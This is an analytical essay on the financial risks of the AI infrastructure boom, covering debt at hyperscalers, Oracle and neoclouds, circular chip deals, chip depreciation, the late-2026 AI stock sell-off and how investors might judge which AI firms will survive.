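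Still, the commitments make it harder for hyperscalers to cut back. MacroMicro reports that four large cloud companies have promised $2.4 trillion for equipment and for leases that haven't started. Spread evenly over 15 years, that would be $40 billion a year for each. The company in the example above would then keep $20 billion of its $60 billion after halving its building. It would survive, but with little left for share buybacks or new projects. Equipment bills would also come due much sooner than rent. Meta seems particularly exposed, because Nikkei estimates its hidden obligations at about $420 billion, nearly three times its recorded debt.

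### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

Oracle has taken on similar commitments with a much smaller business. In the financial year that ended in May 2025, it had revenue of about $57 billion, and its capital spending slightly exceeded the cash from its operations. It then sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 and another $30 billion in February 2026, according to IESE Insight. Together, the two sales raised about ten months' worth of revenue. Oracle also arranged loans tied to particular data center projects in Texas and Wisconsin.

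Much of this construction serves one customer, OpenAI, which said in 2025 that its partnership with Oracle would exceed $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue at the time of the deal. If OpenAI paid only half, Oracle would receive $30 billion a year less than expected and still owe money on the sites. OpenAI's revenue was well below its own forecast in November 2026, so such a shortfall isn't a remote possibility.

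Oracle's older business gives it some protection because companies run payroll, accounts and other essential work on its databases and can't easily leave. The old telephone companies had similarly loyal customers, but they bought failed networks cheaply after the telecom crash, while Oracle is paying boom prices.

### How a neocloud runs out of money

CoreWeave had about $50 billion in debt in October 2026, and one of its bonds yielded around 15%, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.5% for Week as AI Infrastructure Debt Draws Scrutiny* (2026). Early in the year, CoreWeave had forecast 2026 revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion, so it owed about four times its expected annual revenue. The 15% yield suggests what CoreWeave would have to pay on similar new debt, though it doesn't raise the interest on bonds already sold.

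The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years reached a record of nearly 1,100 basis points, or 11% of the insured amount each year, on November 5, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If lenders recover 40% after a default, as is commonly assumed, they lose 60%. The price then implies a yearly chance of default of about 11% ÷ 60%, or 18%, and a chance of about 60% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk.

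A simplified neocloud shows why lenders worry. It borrows $8 billion at 10% to buy chips and repays the loan in five equal yearly payments:

yearly payment = loan × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−years)

This gives $8 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−5), or about $2.1 billion a year. The neocloud takes in $4 billion in rent and spends $1 billion on electricity, staff and other running costs. The table compares it with a debt-free rival that owns the same chips:

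| Billions of dollars a year | Before | Rental prices fall 30% | Same fall, no debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Running costs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loan payments | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Cash left | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.8 |

The neocloud runs short of cash if prices fall by more than 22%. If it had borrowed at 15%, its payments would be $2.4 billion a year, and it would run short after a fall of about 15%. Both thresholds assume that every chip is still in use.

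If the firm saves the $1.8 billion it earns in two good years and prices then fall, it can use that money to cover the shortfall until the loan ends. Growing neoclouds usually spend such earnings on more chips instead.

Long contracts protect a neocloud from falling prices, provided that its customers can pay. CoreWeave relies on a few large customers. Microsoft supplied 62% of its revenue in 2024, and by autumn 2025 OpenAI had promised it up to $22.4 billion and Meta up to $14.2 billion. Meta can afford to honor a contract it regrets, but OpenAI's ability to pay depends on its growth and on raising money from investors. A customer may also try to get out of its contract if a project runs late. Reuters cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by the neoclouds Nebius, IREN and Nscale.

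### Builders with thin margins

BIS is especially worried about the engineering and construction contractors that build data centers, because their finances are comparatively weak. Suppose a contractor earns $500 million on $10 billion in revenue, with $8.5 billion in variable costs and $1 billion in fixed costs. If hyperscalers cut its work by 30%, its profit drops to $50 million, and a slightly deeper cut causes a loss. Nvidia would still earn more than $50 billion a quarter if its sales fell 30% and its margin stayed at the current level.

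Companies that own data centers and lease them out could lose their tenants early, since BIS notes that many of their long contracts with hyperscalers contain exit clauses. An owner that borrows for 20 years and loses its tenant after four must find another tenant, probably when other owners are looking too. A residual value guarantee would reduce the owner's loss, but only up to the guarantee's limit.

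Projects can also stop for reasons unrelated to demand. Reuters reports that, after the midterm elections in November, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the data center capacity expected in the United States in 2028 at risk. Such pauses would hurt builders but could help firms that already own working data centers, because scarcity would keep rents high.

### How long AI chips keep their value

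Even the debt-free rival in the example may have made a bad investment. It paid $8 billion for chips that earn $1.8 billion a year after prices fall. If the chips become worthless after five years, its return is only about 4% a year. The return rises to about 13% a year if they last seven years at the same rent, but if they last three, the firm loses about a third of its money.

Investors disagree about which of these lifetimes is realistic. In November 2025 Michael Burry, who bet successfully against American mortgages before 2008, accused the hyperscalers of exaggerating their profits by overestimating how long their chips last. A company that buys $60 billion of chips records a cost of $10 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, but $20 billion a year if it expects three. Burry thought two to three years was realistic because Nvidia releases better chips so often. He estimated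 that the companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Nvidia replied that customers still use its old chips, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that same month that chips shipped six years earlier were running at full capacity. Buyers disagree with one another about how long servers last. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years.

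Both sides are partly right, because a chip can work perfectly and still lose its value. Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run, while a new chip does three times as much work for the same running cost. When computing is scarce, customers will pay $6 an hour for the new chip and still need the old one at $2. If a glut then pushes the new chip's rent down to $1.50, the old chip, which does a third of the work, can charge only 50 cents, which covers its running cost and leaves its owner nothing.

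Kress's evidence comes from a period of shortage, when even old chips were in demand. It is a good answer to the claim that chips wear out or become useless within three years, but it doesn't show what they would be worth after a fall in AI spending. Burry's estimate has the opposite weakness, because frequent new products don't make old chips worthless if demand grows fast enough to use both.

An accounting mistake doesn't by itself endanger a company that has already paid for its chips. It is much more dangerous for a borrower whose chips lose their value before the loan is repaid, and for whoever guaranteed that value. Chipmakers often promise lenders that the chips securing a loan will keep a minimum value, according to a Chinese summary of the Fed's November report. In a glut, they would have to pay on these promises while their own sales were falling.

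### A circular deal, step by step

Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave are a clear example of circular financing:

1. Nvidia buys shares in CoreWeave. In January 2026 it paid $2 billion for new ones.
2. CoreWeave adds much larger loans, with chips and customer contracts as security, and buys Nvidia's chips.
3. CoreWeave rents the chips to customers such as OpenAI, in which Nvidia also owns shares.
4. If CoreWeave can't rent out some of its computing, Nvidia has promised to buy it until 2032. The companies put the initial value of this promise at $6.3 billion in September 2025.

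According to Lichtenberg, the ECB objects that such deals inflate the revenue investors expect, because demand is "partly driven by that firm's own financing decisions". The demand is still real, since OpenAI's customers use the computing and most of the money comes from outside lenders.

Lenders therefore bear much of the risk. Suppose a chipmaker invests $2 billion in the neocloud from the earlier example, which spends its $8 billion loan on the chipmaker's products. At Nvidia's margin, the chips cost $2 billion to make. If the neocloud fails at once and its shares become worthless, the chipmaker has spent $4 billion and received $8 billion. The telecom equipment maker Lucent was in a much worse position because it had lent its customers the money itself. But a chipmaker that guarantees its customers' loans takes on some of the lenders' risk. If the chipmaker in this example had guaranteed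 half of the $8 billion loan and the lenders recovered nothing from the chips, it would owe them $4 billion, which would wipe out its gain.

One firm's failure could spread to others. Suppose a model developer that supplies 40% of the neocloud's revenue stops paying. Revenue falls to $2.4 billion, which leaves $1.4 billion after running costs to meet loan payments of $2.1 billion. The neocloud defaults, and its lenders seize the chips and rent them out or sell them for whatever they can get. That pushes down rental prices for other neoclouds, some of which can't survive a fall of 22%. New loans also become more expensive for all of them. The chipmaker loses its investments in the neocloud and the developer, pays on its guarantees, and has to compete with its own second-hand chips.

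Many lenders outside the AI industry would share the losses. According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier data center debt. By October 2026, debt sales tied to advanced computing had exceeded $680 billion for the year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI-related borrowers, but that includes loans to hyperscalers and electric utilities, and most of those loans would probably be safe. The ECB thinks European banks have little direct exposure to AI but could suffer through their links with other lenders.

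Secrecy could make a panic worse. The BIS warns that companies disclose little about these deals and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. Lenders who can't tell which neoclouds are in trouble may stop lending to all of them, including sound ones.

### Do suppliers win whoever wins above them?

Some investors prefer infrastructure firms because they don't have to guess which model or application will succeed. Recent results support them. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook each other several times in 2026, while Nvidia's revenue rose by 20% in the third quarter. But Nvidia's sales still depend partly on which AI companies win. Google trains its models on chips it designs, so Nvidia would probably lose sales if Google took customers from OpenAI, even if people used AI just as much.

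The opposing view is that suppliers suffer most, because their sales depend on how fast their customers expand. Suppose cloud companies need one million chips this year and two million next year, so they buy one million more. If they need 2.5 million the year after, they buy only half a million. Chip sales then fall by half, even though the use of AI has grown by 25%.

Replacement sales would soften such a fall. If a fifth of the two million chips wear out or become obsolete that year, cloud companies buy another 400,000, and total sales fall only slightly below one million. If chips lasted ten years, the companies would need only half as many replacements. Longer lifetimes therefore help neoclouds and their lenders but reduce Nvidia's future sales.

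The argument that suppliers always win is weakest for neoclouds, which supply model developers but have borrowed as if demand were certain. A fall in orders threatens Nvidia's growth much more than its survival. Nvidia can meet its forecast of 75% growth only if customers spend far more than they did in 2026 or give it a much larger share of their spending.

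## Does a market fall separate strong firms from weak ones?

The sell-off of autumn 2026 only partly separated strong AI firms from weak ones. Heavily indebted neoclouds lost about half their value in a month, and hyperscalers fell less. But Nvidia, one of the most profitable companies in the world, also lost nearly half its value. After the market peaks of 2000 and 2021, most of the large failures came a year or more later, and some of the companies whose shares fell furthest early on survived.

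### What would count as sorting

People who expect a correction to separate strong firms from weak ones predict that the weak firms' shares will fall further and stay down, while the strong firms' shares will recover. To test this prediction, we have to classify firms by their profits, cash and debt before prices fall. If we call a firm weak because its shares fell, the prediction is true by definition.

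The claim that a market fall separates strong firms from weak ones would be wrong if shares in firms with plenty of cash fell as far as shares in firms short of it, or if both groups recovered equally well. It would also be of little use to investors if the firms whose shares fell furthest were no more likely than others to fail.

The size of a fall is weaker evidence than the recovery, because debt magnifies share price changes in both directions. Suppose two firms each own data centers worth $100 billion. One has no debt, and the other owes $60 billion, so its shares are worth $40 billion. If the data centers lose 20% of their value, the debt-free firm's shares fall by 20%, while the indebted firm's shares fall by half, to $20 billion. If the data centers then regain their value, the indebted firm's shares double. These price changes can happen without investors learning anything new about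 either firm.

We can measure a recovery by how much of the loss a share has regained:

share of loss regained = (current price − lowest price) ÷ (peak price − lowest price)

A share that falls from $100 to $50 and climbs back to $70 has regained 40% of its loss, but it is still 30% below its peak.

### From the October peak to early December

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record of almost 27,600 on October 6. Two days later, CoreWeave fell by about 7%, its fellow neocloud Nebius by 6% and Oracle by 5%, while cloud software companies barely moved (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*). Oracle and the neoclouds fell again the next week because of worries about CoreWeave's debt (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). In the week to October 16, the Nasdaq lost 4.5% and the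 S&P 500 only 1.9%, according to EconoTimes.

The heaviest losses came in November. On November 5, two days after the American midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its largest one-day loss since April 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). By November 11, the index had regained almost all of that loss, and CoreWeave rose 24.7% in one day (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*).

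Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company on November 12, and prices soon fell again. In the week to November 20, the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest companies outside finance, lost 10.4%, its worst week since March 2020. An index of chip companies lost 17.1%, its worst week since 2001. That Friday, the Nasdaq 100 briefly traded in a bear market, more than 20% below its record (Faisal, 2026, *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market*).

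Shares recovered in late November but fell again on December 4. Investors were worried about OpenAI's weak revenue and a news report that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

| Close | Nasdaq Composite | Below its record | S&P 500 | Below its record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
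| November 5 | 24,315 | 12% | 7,354 | About 6% |
| November 20 | 22,618 | 18% | 6,910 | About 12% |
| December 1 | 24,800 | 10% | 7,404 | About 5% |
| December 4 | 24,187 | 12% | 7,297 | About 7% |

By December 1, the Nasdaq had recovered 44% of its losses through November 20, but by December 4 the recovery had shrunk to 31% of those losses.

### Which firms fell furthest

| Firm | Layer | Fall | Recovery by early December |
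|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Infrastructure (chips) | 48% from October 6 to November 20 | About 34% below its record on December 1, then fell 3% on December 2 and 7.8% on December 4 |
| AMD | Infrastructure (chips) | 17.3% on November 5, and more than 20% in the week to November 20 | Rose 8.4% on December 1, fell 8.0% on December 4 |
| CoreWeave | Infrastructure (neocloud) | At least half from October 6 to November 5, and 12% on November 20 | Fell almost 12% on December 4 |
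| Oracle | Infrastructure (cloud) | About 5% on October 8 | None: lowest price in more than three years on December 4 |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet | Hyperscalers | 2% to 4% each on November 5 | Mixed: Amazon rose 1.5% on December 1, Alphabet fell more than 2% on December 2 |
| Snowflake, Cloudflare | Software | 9% and 12% on October 30 | No clear trend across software companies |
| Anthropic | Model developer | 8.5% on November 20, its second day of trading | Record close on December 2 |

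November 5 gives the fairest comparison between layers, because a one-day fall can't be compared with a fall over six weeks. AMD fell by 17.3% that day, CoreWeave by 9.8%, Nvidia by 9.3% and the four hyperscalers by 2% to 4%. The hyperscalers' small losses fit the claim that strong firms hold up better. AMD is an exception, since it was profitable but fell further than the heavily indebted CoreWeave. However, CoreWeave had also fallen the day before, and *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that it was heading for a two-day loss of 18%.

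Nvidia is the largest exception. Despite its large profits, by November 20 its shares had fallen almost as far as those of the neoclouds that borrow to buy its chips. By December 1, Nvidia had regained about 29% of its loss, while the S&P 500 had regained more than half, based on the falls reported in AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Nvidia then fell again over the next few days, to roughly 40% below its record.

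Oracle and Anthropic fit the claim better. Oracle had borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, and its shares kept falling as OpenAI missed its revenue target. Anthropic's shares rose 11.0% on November 27 and 15.9% on the next trading day, a two-day gain of 29%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). They closed at a record high on December 2 after rising five days in a row, as TMTPost reports in *美股收评：道指日线七连涨，Anthropic再创收盘新高，英伟达跌3%*. On December 4, Forlini put them about 45% above the offer price of $83. But Anthropic first traded on November 19, one day before the market's low, so its shares missed nearly all of the fall.

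Investors distinguished between OpenAI and Anthropic on December 4. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within one day in Tokyo. In New York that afternoon, CoreWeave was down 11.8% and Anthropic only 1%, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). If investors had been losing faith in every AI company, Anthropic would probably have fallen further.

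Software companies' shares moved mainly on their own earnings reports. The advertising technology company AppLovin gained 31% on November 5, one of the worst days of the sell-off, because its revenue and profit beat forecasts. The security company SentinelOne rose on December 4 after raising its revenue forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Three days earlier, Rubrik had fallen by more than 13% and Okta by almost 5%, despite good results, because their forecasts disappointed investors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

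None of these software companies closely resembles private firms such as Harvey and Cursor, so falling share prices so far provide very little evidence about the application firms that many investors expect to fail first.

### Causes that had little to do with a firm's strength

Nvidia's shares fell partly because its chief executive, Huang, resigned after reports about personal conduct. They lost 23% in the week between his resignation and November 23, when the board reversed it, so they must already have been about 32% below their record when that week began. By December 1 they had recovered to 34% below the record, which roughly made up for the worst week but for none of the earlier fall. We can't attribute all of that week's loss to the resignation, because the 14% fall on November 20 followed reports that American regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to IANS's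 *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026).

A resignation changes little about how much cash a company has, but an accounting investigation or a late filing could reveal a real weakness. Investors also had to guess what angry lawmakers might do about Nvidia chips reaching China. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), said investors had "basically decided to give Jensen a pass" but lawmakers had not.

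The midterm elections also hurt firms for reasons unrelated to their finances. Voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would limit data center construction. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, told clients on November 5 that growth in the industry's capital spending would now peak in 2027 rather than 2028 or 2029. He expected companies to abandon at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States. Ives still expected the largest technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Oreskovic's article.

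That news was worst for companies that sell equipment for new data centers, whether or not they had debts. This can explain why AMD's shares fell much further than Microsoft's on November 5, even if AMD was no more likely to fail. Shares in GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, fell 7.5% the same day.

Higher interest rates lower the price of any company whose largest profits lie far in the future, even a strong one with no debt. If investors demand a return of 9% a year, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $42 today. If they demand 10%, it is worth $39, or 9% less. A profit of $100 due next year loses less than 1% of its value. Higher rates do more lasting damage to a company that has to refinance. If CoreWeave refinanced all of its $50 billion of debt at rates one percentage point higher, it would pay another $500 million a year in interest.

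But interest rates can't explain the timing of the largest moves. The ten-year US Treasury yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on November 5, when AI shares plunged, and rose from 4.93% to 5.05% on December 1, when they recovered. Rates probably mattered more as a steady pressure. Reuters reports that worries about the neoclouds' financing began when US rates rose in late summer.

### A verdict on financing, or a panic

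Analysts disagreed in November about what the falls meant. Croucher thought investors were judging how companies pay for AI, not the technology. He argued that one company's crisis couldn't explain such a broad fall and that the chip companies' results had contained no bad surprises. Ives called it a "panic driven sell-off" with several unrelated causes and advised clients not to sell. In *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*, Thoelcke (2026) wrote that the two companies' next results would show whether the crash was an overreaction or an accurate warning.

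If investors were panicking, we would expect them to sell nearly everything and then buy it back quickly. The week to November 20 partly fit that pattern, because the S&P 500 lost 8.6% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which contains fewer technology companies than the Nasdaq, lost 8%. If investors were judging firms by their financing, firms that depend on lenders should stay down while others recover. December 4 looked more like that, because most American shares rose while CoreWeave and Oracle fell sharply. But Nvidia and AMD also fell by about 8%, and neither depends on lenders as CoreWeave does.

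Luke Lango, a technology analyst, said on December 1 that "sellers are running out of ammunition" because bad news was no longer pushing prices to new lows. AI shares fell sharply three days later, though the main indexes stayed above their November lows. Two months of price data is not enough to settle the disagreement.

Bank of America's November survey of fund managers shows more directly what worried professional investors. Between November 6 and 12, the bank questioned 169 people who together managed $461 billion, according to East Money's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). They answered after the fall of November 5 but before the worse week that ended on November 20, and mostly before Huang resigned.

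The "net overweight" in technology fell from 37% to 12%, its largest monthly drop since June 2006. This figure is the percentage of managers who hold more technology stock than their benchmark index, minus the percentage who hold less. It doesn't measure how much of their portfolios is in technology.

The managers' other answers were mostly about spending and debt:

| Question | Answer in November |
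|---|---|
| Are companies investing too much? | A net 38% said yes, a record |
| Will a hyperscaler announce a cut in capital spending within six months? | 52% expected one |
| Should companies raise capital spending? | 16% said yes, the lowest share since May 2020 |
| What is the biggest risk? | 34% named an AI bubble, up from 23% in October |
| Where is a credit crisis most likely to start? | 38% said hyperscaler bonds, 30% said private credit |

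The first figure comes from Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, and the fourth from Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). Stringham, who runs a firm that helps companies adopt AI, concludes that investors have begun to separate spending from results. The survey only partly supports this. Managers had become more worried about spending, but they were answering about the industry as a whole, not individual firms.

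The answer about hyperscaler bonds is surprising, since hyperscalers' shares had fallen least on November 5, but the two can be consistent. Hyperscalers are unlikely to default, but they borrow so much that even mild doubts about their bonds could unsettle lenders everywhere. Shareholders may also have welcomed the prospect of lower spending. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager whom Croucher cites, thinks a slowdown would leave the hyperscalers with more cash.

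Fund managers weren't preparing for a crash. Only 3% expected a recession, and they held just 3.6% of their assets in cash, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). The bank's strategists thought that the euphoria about AI had ended but that investors weren't fearful enough to make shares a good purchase.

When funds hold little cash, shares in strong firms can fall along with shares in weak ones. Suppose a fund with $1 billion in assets holds $36 million in cash and its investors withdraw $100 million. The manager has to sell $64 million of shares within days, and shares in huge companies such as Nvidia are among the easiest to sell. In the same survey, managers named chip shares as the most crowded trade, meaning the one that too many investors had already made. Nvidia and AMD may therefore have fallen so far partly because so many investors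 owned them.

### How long failures took after earlier peaks

Some of the companies that lost the most value early in the dot-com crash did fail, including drkoop.com and eToys, which fell much further than Amazon and eBay in the spring of 2000 and later went bankrupt. But Demers and Lev found that companies closer to running out of cash didn't tend to lose more value in those months, so the early falls were a poor guide to which companies most urgently needed money. The falls became an even worse guide as the crash went on, because Amazon and Cisco also lost most of their value, and by the time failures were common, investors could no longer use the size of a fall to tell future winners from dying companies.

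The technology downturn of 2022 followed a boom during the pandemic. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero to more than 4% within a year, and many companies that had grown quickly while people stayed at home lost customers or stopped growing. The Nasdaq fell by 36% between November 2021 and December 2022, then regained its record in early 2024. These well-known companies had very different fates:

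| Company | Fall from its 2021 peak to its 2022 low | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 66% | Passed its old record in May 2023 |
| Netflix | 76% | Passed its old record in August 2024 |
| Meta | 77% | Passed its old record in January 2024 |
| WeWork (office rental) | About 90% | Bankrupt in November 2023 |
| Carvana (online car sales) | 99% | Passed its old record in July 2025 |
| Core Scientific (bitcoin mining) | More than 99% | Bankrupt in December 2022 |

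Early share-price losses would have misled investors about Netflix and WeWork. Netflix reached its low in May 2022, six months after the Nasdaq's peak, and by then had lost a larger share of its value than WeWork had. Netflix was profitable and WeWork was losing money, so their accounts were a better guide to their strength than their share prices.

An investor looking only at accounts would have expected Carvana to fail too, since it had large losses and heavy debts. It survived partly because its lenders agreed in 2023 to reduce its debt by more than $1.2 billion and postpone payments. Core Scientific had also borrowed to buy machines that lost their value, much as a neocloud does, but it ran out of cash before reaching such a deal. It kept operating during its bankruptcy and later rented data center space to CoreWeave.

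These six companies are only examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often a large fall leads to failure. But they show that a share can lose 99% of its value and still recover, though someone who bought Carvana at its peak waited four years to break even.

Large companies usually took at least a year to fail after the market's peak:

| Company | Bankruptcy | Months after the Nasdaq's peak |
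|---|---|---|
| eToys | March 2001 | 12 |
| Webvan | July 2001 | 16 |
| Exodus | September 2001 | 18 |
| Global Crossing | January 2002 | 22 |
| WorldCom | July 2002 | 28 |
| Core Scientific | December 2022 | 13 |
| WeWork | November 2023 | 24 |
| 23andMe (genetic testing) | March 2025 | 40 |

Smaller firms sometimes failed sooner. The internet provider ZipLink closed in November 2000, eight months after the Nasdaq's peak. Private start-ups can take longer to fail because many raise enough money during a boom to last several years. Carta, which keeps ownership records for start-ups, counted 769 closures among its customers in 2023 and 966 in 2024, when the Nasdaq was already reaching new highs.

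If large AI companies fail after similar delays, the first bankruptcies would come around October 2027 and some not until 2030. The absence of large failures by December 2026 is therefore no evidence that the weak firms are safe.

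## How can investors judge which AI firms will survive, and does picking them pay?

Investors can check AI firms' cash, debts, customers and commitments to identify many of those that would struggle if funding dried up. Making money from this is much harder, because a firm can survive for decades and still be worth less than its shareholders paid. Some professionals have chosen technology shares well, but most fund managers haven't done so consistently.

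### Can the firm pay its bills?

Runway is the easiest test to calculate, though in 2000 it flagged Amazon along with companies that failed. Its main weakness is that burn rates change. In February 2026, OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year and $115 billion in total through 2029, according to om.co's *Mad Money & The Big AI Race* (2026). OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter alone was $13.5 billion. The figures may define losses differently, but anyone who relied on the February forecast would have greatly overestimated the company's runway.

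Investors can allow for this by recalculating runway under worse conditions. OpenAI's cash would last almost three years at its 2026 burn rate, which is 80% higher than planned. If the burn rate rose by another 80%, the cash would last about 19 months.

Free cash flow shows whether a firm needs outside money, but leasing can make the firm's finances look stronger than they are. Buying $10 billion of chips reduces a company's free cash flow by $10 billion that year, while leasing them for $2.5 billion a year over five years reduces it by only $2.5 billion in the first year, although the company pays $12.5 billion in total. For some leases, American accounting rules treat part of each payment as repaying a loan, and that part never reduces free cash flow.

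Investors also check when debts fall due. If two firms each owe $20 billion, but one must repay $8 billion next spring and the other has no repayments due until 2035, only the first depends on lenders' willingness to lend next spring. In *Is It a Bubble?*, Howard Marks (2025), co-founder of Oaktree, an investment firm that specializes in debt, also suggests checking the quality of the assets behind a loan and whether the borrower has another source of cash.

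Long-term debt protects the borrower by shifting risk to the lender. Meta and Alphabet sold 30-year bonds that paid at most one percentage point more than Treasury bonds, and Marks questions whether that is enough to compensate lenders for 30 years of technological uncertainty. A shareholder who checks only repayment dates can overlook obligations off the balance sheet, or loan conditions that let lenders demand early repayment.

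Credit default swap prices change daily, so they can be more current than a company's accounts. But they also rise when banks buy swaps to insure large loans, even if the borrower is no weaker, and most start-ups have no swaps on their debt. Lenders also don't always spot trouble before shareholders do. In October 2026, CoreWeave's bond yields jumped in the same week that its shares fell, according to 华尔街见闻's *霍华德·马克斯：如果所有人都在谈论泡沫，那么泡沫可能还没破* (2026), a Chinese news report.

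Purchase commitments can be a heavier burden than debt, but the announced totals are only a rough guide to that burden. Marks noted in December 2025 that OpenAI had made commitments of $1.4 trillion and that the company said it had ways to back out. To judge the danger, an investor needs to know how much is due each year, what it would cost to cancel, and whether the firm could resell computing it didn't need, though resale would bring in very little in a glut.

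### Where does the revenue come from?

A firm that passes these tests can still fail if a large customer stops paying. American companies must disclose when one customer supplies at least 10% of a year's revenue. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that such rules cover a single year or a single transaction, so they can leave out a huge contract whose payments have barely begun. The newsletter calculated that AI developers' largest commitments to Oracle were 9.9 times Oracle's yearly revenue. For the neocloud Nscale, which had very little revenue yet, the figure was 3,133 times.

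Many suppliers also depend on the same customer. On October 8, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the roughly $70 billion investors had been using. Much of the difference came from different ways of counting sales through cloud partners. Shares in seven suppliers fell 3% to 8% that day, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of OpenAI in anything the seven filed that day or the next. An investor who owned all seven would have been less diversified than the number of companies suggested.

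Revenue is also less reliable when the seller helped fund the purchase. Marks cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that circular deals would account for 15% of Nvidia's sales in 2026. If Nvidia's third-quarter revenue had been 15% lower and production costs had stayed at the same share of sales, its operating profit would have been about $64 billion instead of $77.5 billion. Losing that revenue would therefore hurt shareholders but wouldn't threaten Nvidia's survival.

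This test is too strict if some of those customers would have bought the chips anyway, and too lenient if the remaining customers also rely on related deals. Fortune's *When the music stops* (2026) notes that model developers can themselves invest in companies that build applications on their models. Marks still considered it an open question how much of the industry's revenue was circular (*AI Hurtles Ahead*, 2026).

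Gross margin depends on which computing costs a firm counts. Leaving out cloud partners' share, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to run its models for customers, but about 25 cents after also paying for research computing. The 85-cent figure would be the better guide if Anthropic could stop training new models and keep its customers. Since customers often switched to newer models in 2026, the 25-cent figure is probably more realistic.

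A firm can also improve its margin by taking on riskier commitments. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which the company says costs much more than computing under its multi-year contracts. This spending equaled 29% of its revenue. If Anthropic signed longer contracts, each unit of computing would cost less, but the company would have to keep paying even if customers left. Investors who look only at the margin would miss that added risk.

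### How investors combine the tests

In his February memo, Marks divided AI companies by how much their investors could lose. He thought it unlikely that buyers of Microsoft, Amazon or Google shares had paid a ruinous price, because AI is only one part of those businesses. He reserved judgment on OpenAI and Anthropic until they went public. He called start-ups worth billions of dollars that had not yet described a strategy or product "lottery tickets."

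Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson whom Marks quotes, looks at how firms pay for data centers. In 2025 he praised Microsoft, Amazon and Google for using their own cash to serve existing customers. He contrasted them with a start-up that borrows to build data centers for another start-up when both are losing money. This distinction is still useful, but it favors the hyperscalers less now that most of them spend more than their operations bring in.

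In *A Layman Thinks About AI*, Marks explains why sorting companies this way doesn't make it easy to profit from them. An investor with a 60% chance of being right on each of four independent questions has only a 13% chance of getting all four right. For AI, he lists six questions: how the technology will develop, how much computing people will want, how firms will compete, who will benefit, whether financing will be available, and when all this will happen. At 60% each, the chance of getting all six right is less than 5%.

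That calculation probably makes the task look too hard. The answers are related, since strong demand for computing would also make financing easier to find. An investor can also make money despite getting some of the answers wrong. Someone who bought Nvidia in 2022 didn't need to know which model developer would lead in 2026.

Marks's firm, Oaktree, could benefit from either an AI boom or a crash. It has invested in a few data centers, and its parent company, Brookfield, was raising a $10 billion fund for AI infrastructure with money from Nvidia. Oaktree also buys the debts of troubled companies, so a crash could bring it business. For the February memo, Marks relied heavily on a tutorial written by Anthropic's model, Claude. He pointed out that Claude's case against a bubble covered the technology and the demand for it, but not whether AI assets were fairly priced.

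### Is the firm worth its price?

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to AP. If shareholders want 10% a year for ten years and receive no dividends, the company must eventually be worth:

$1.75 trillion × 1.10^10 = about $4.5 trillion

At 25 times earnings, that requires a yearly profit of about $180 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, but a $180 billion profit isn't impossible, since Nvidia's operating profit was running at about $310 billion a year.

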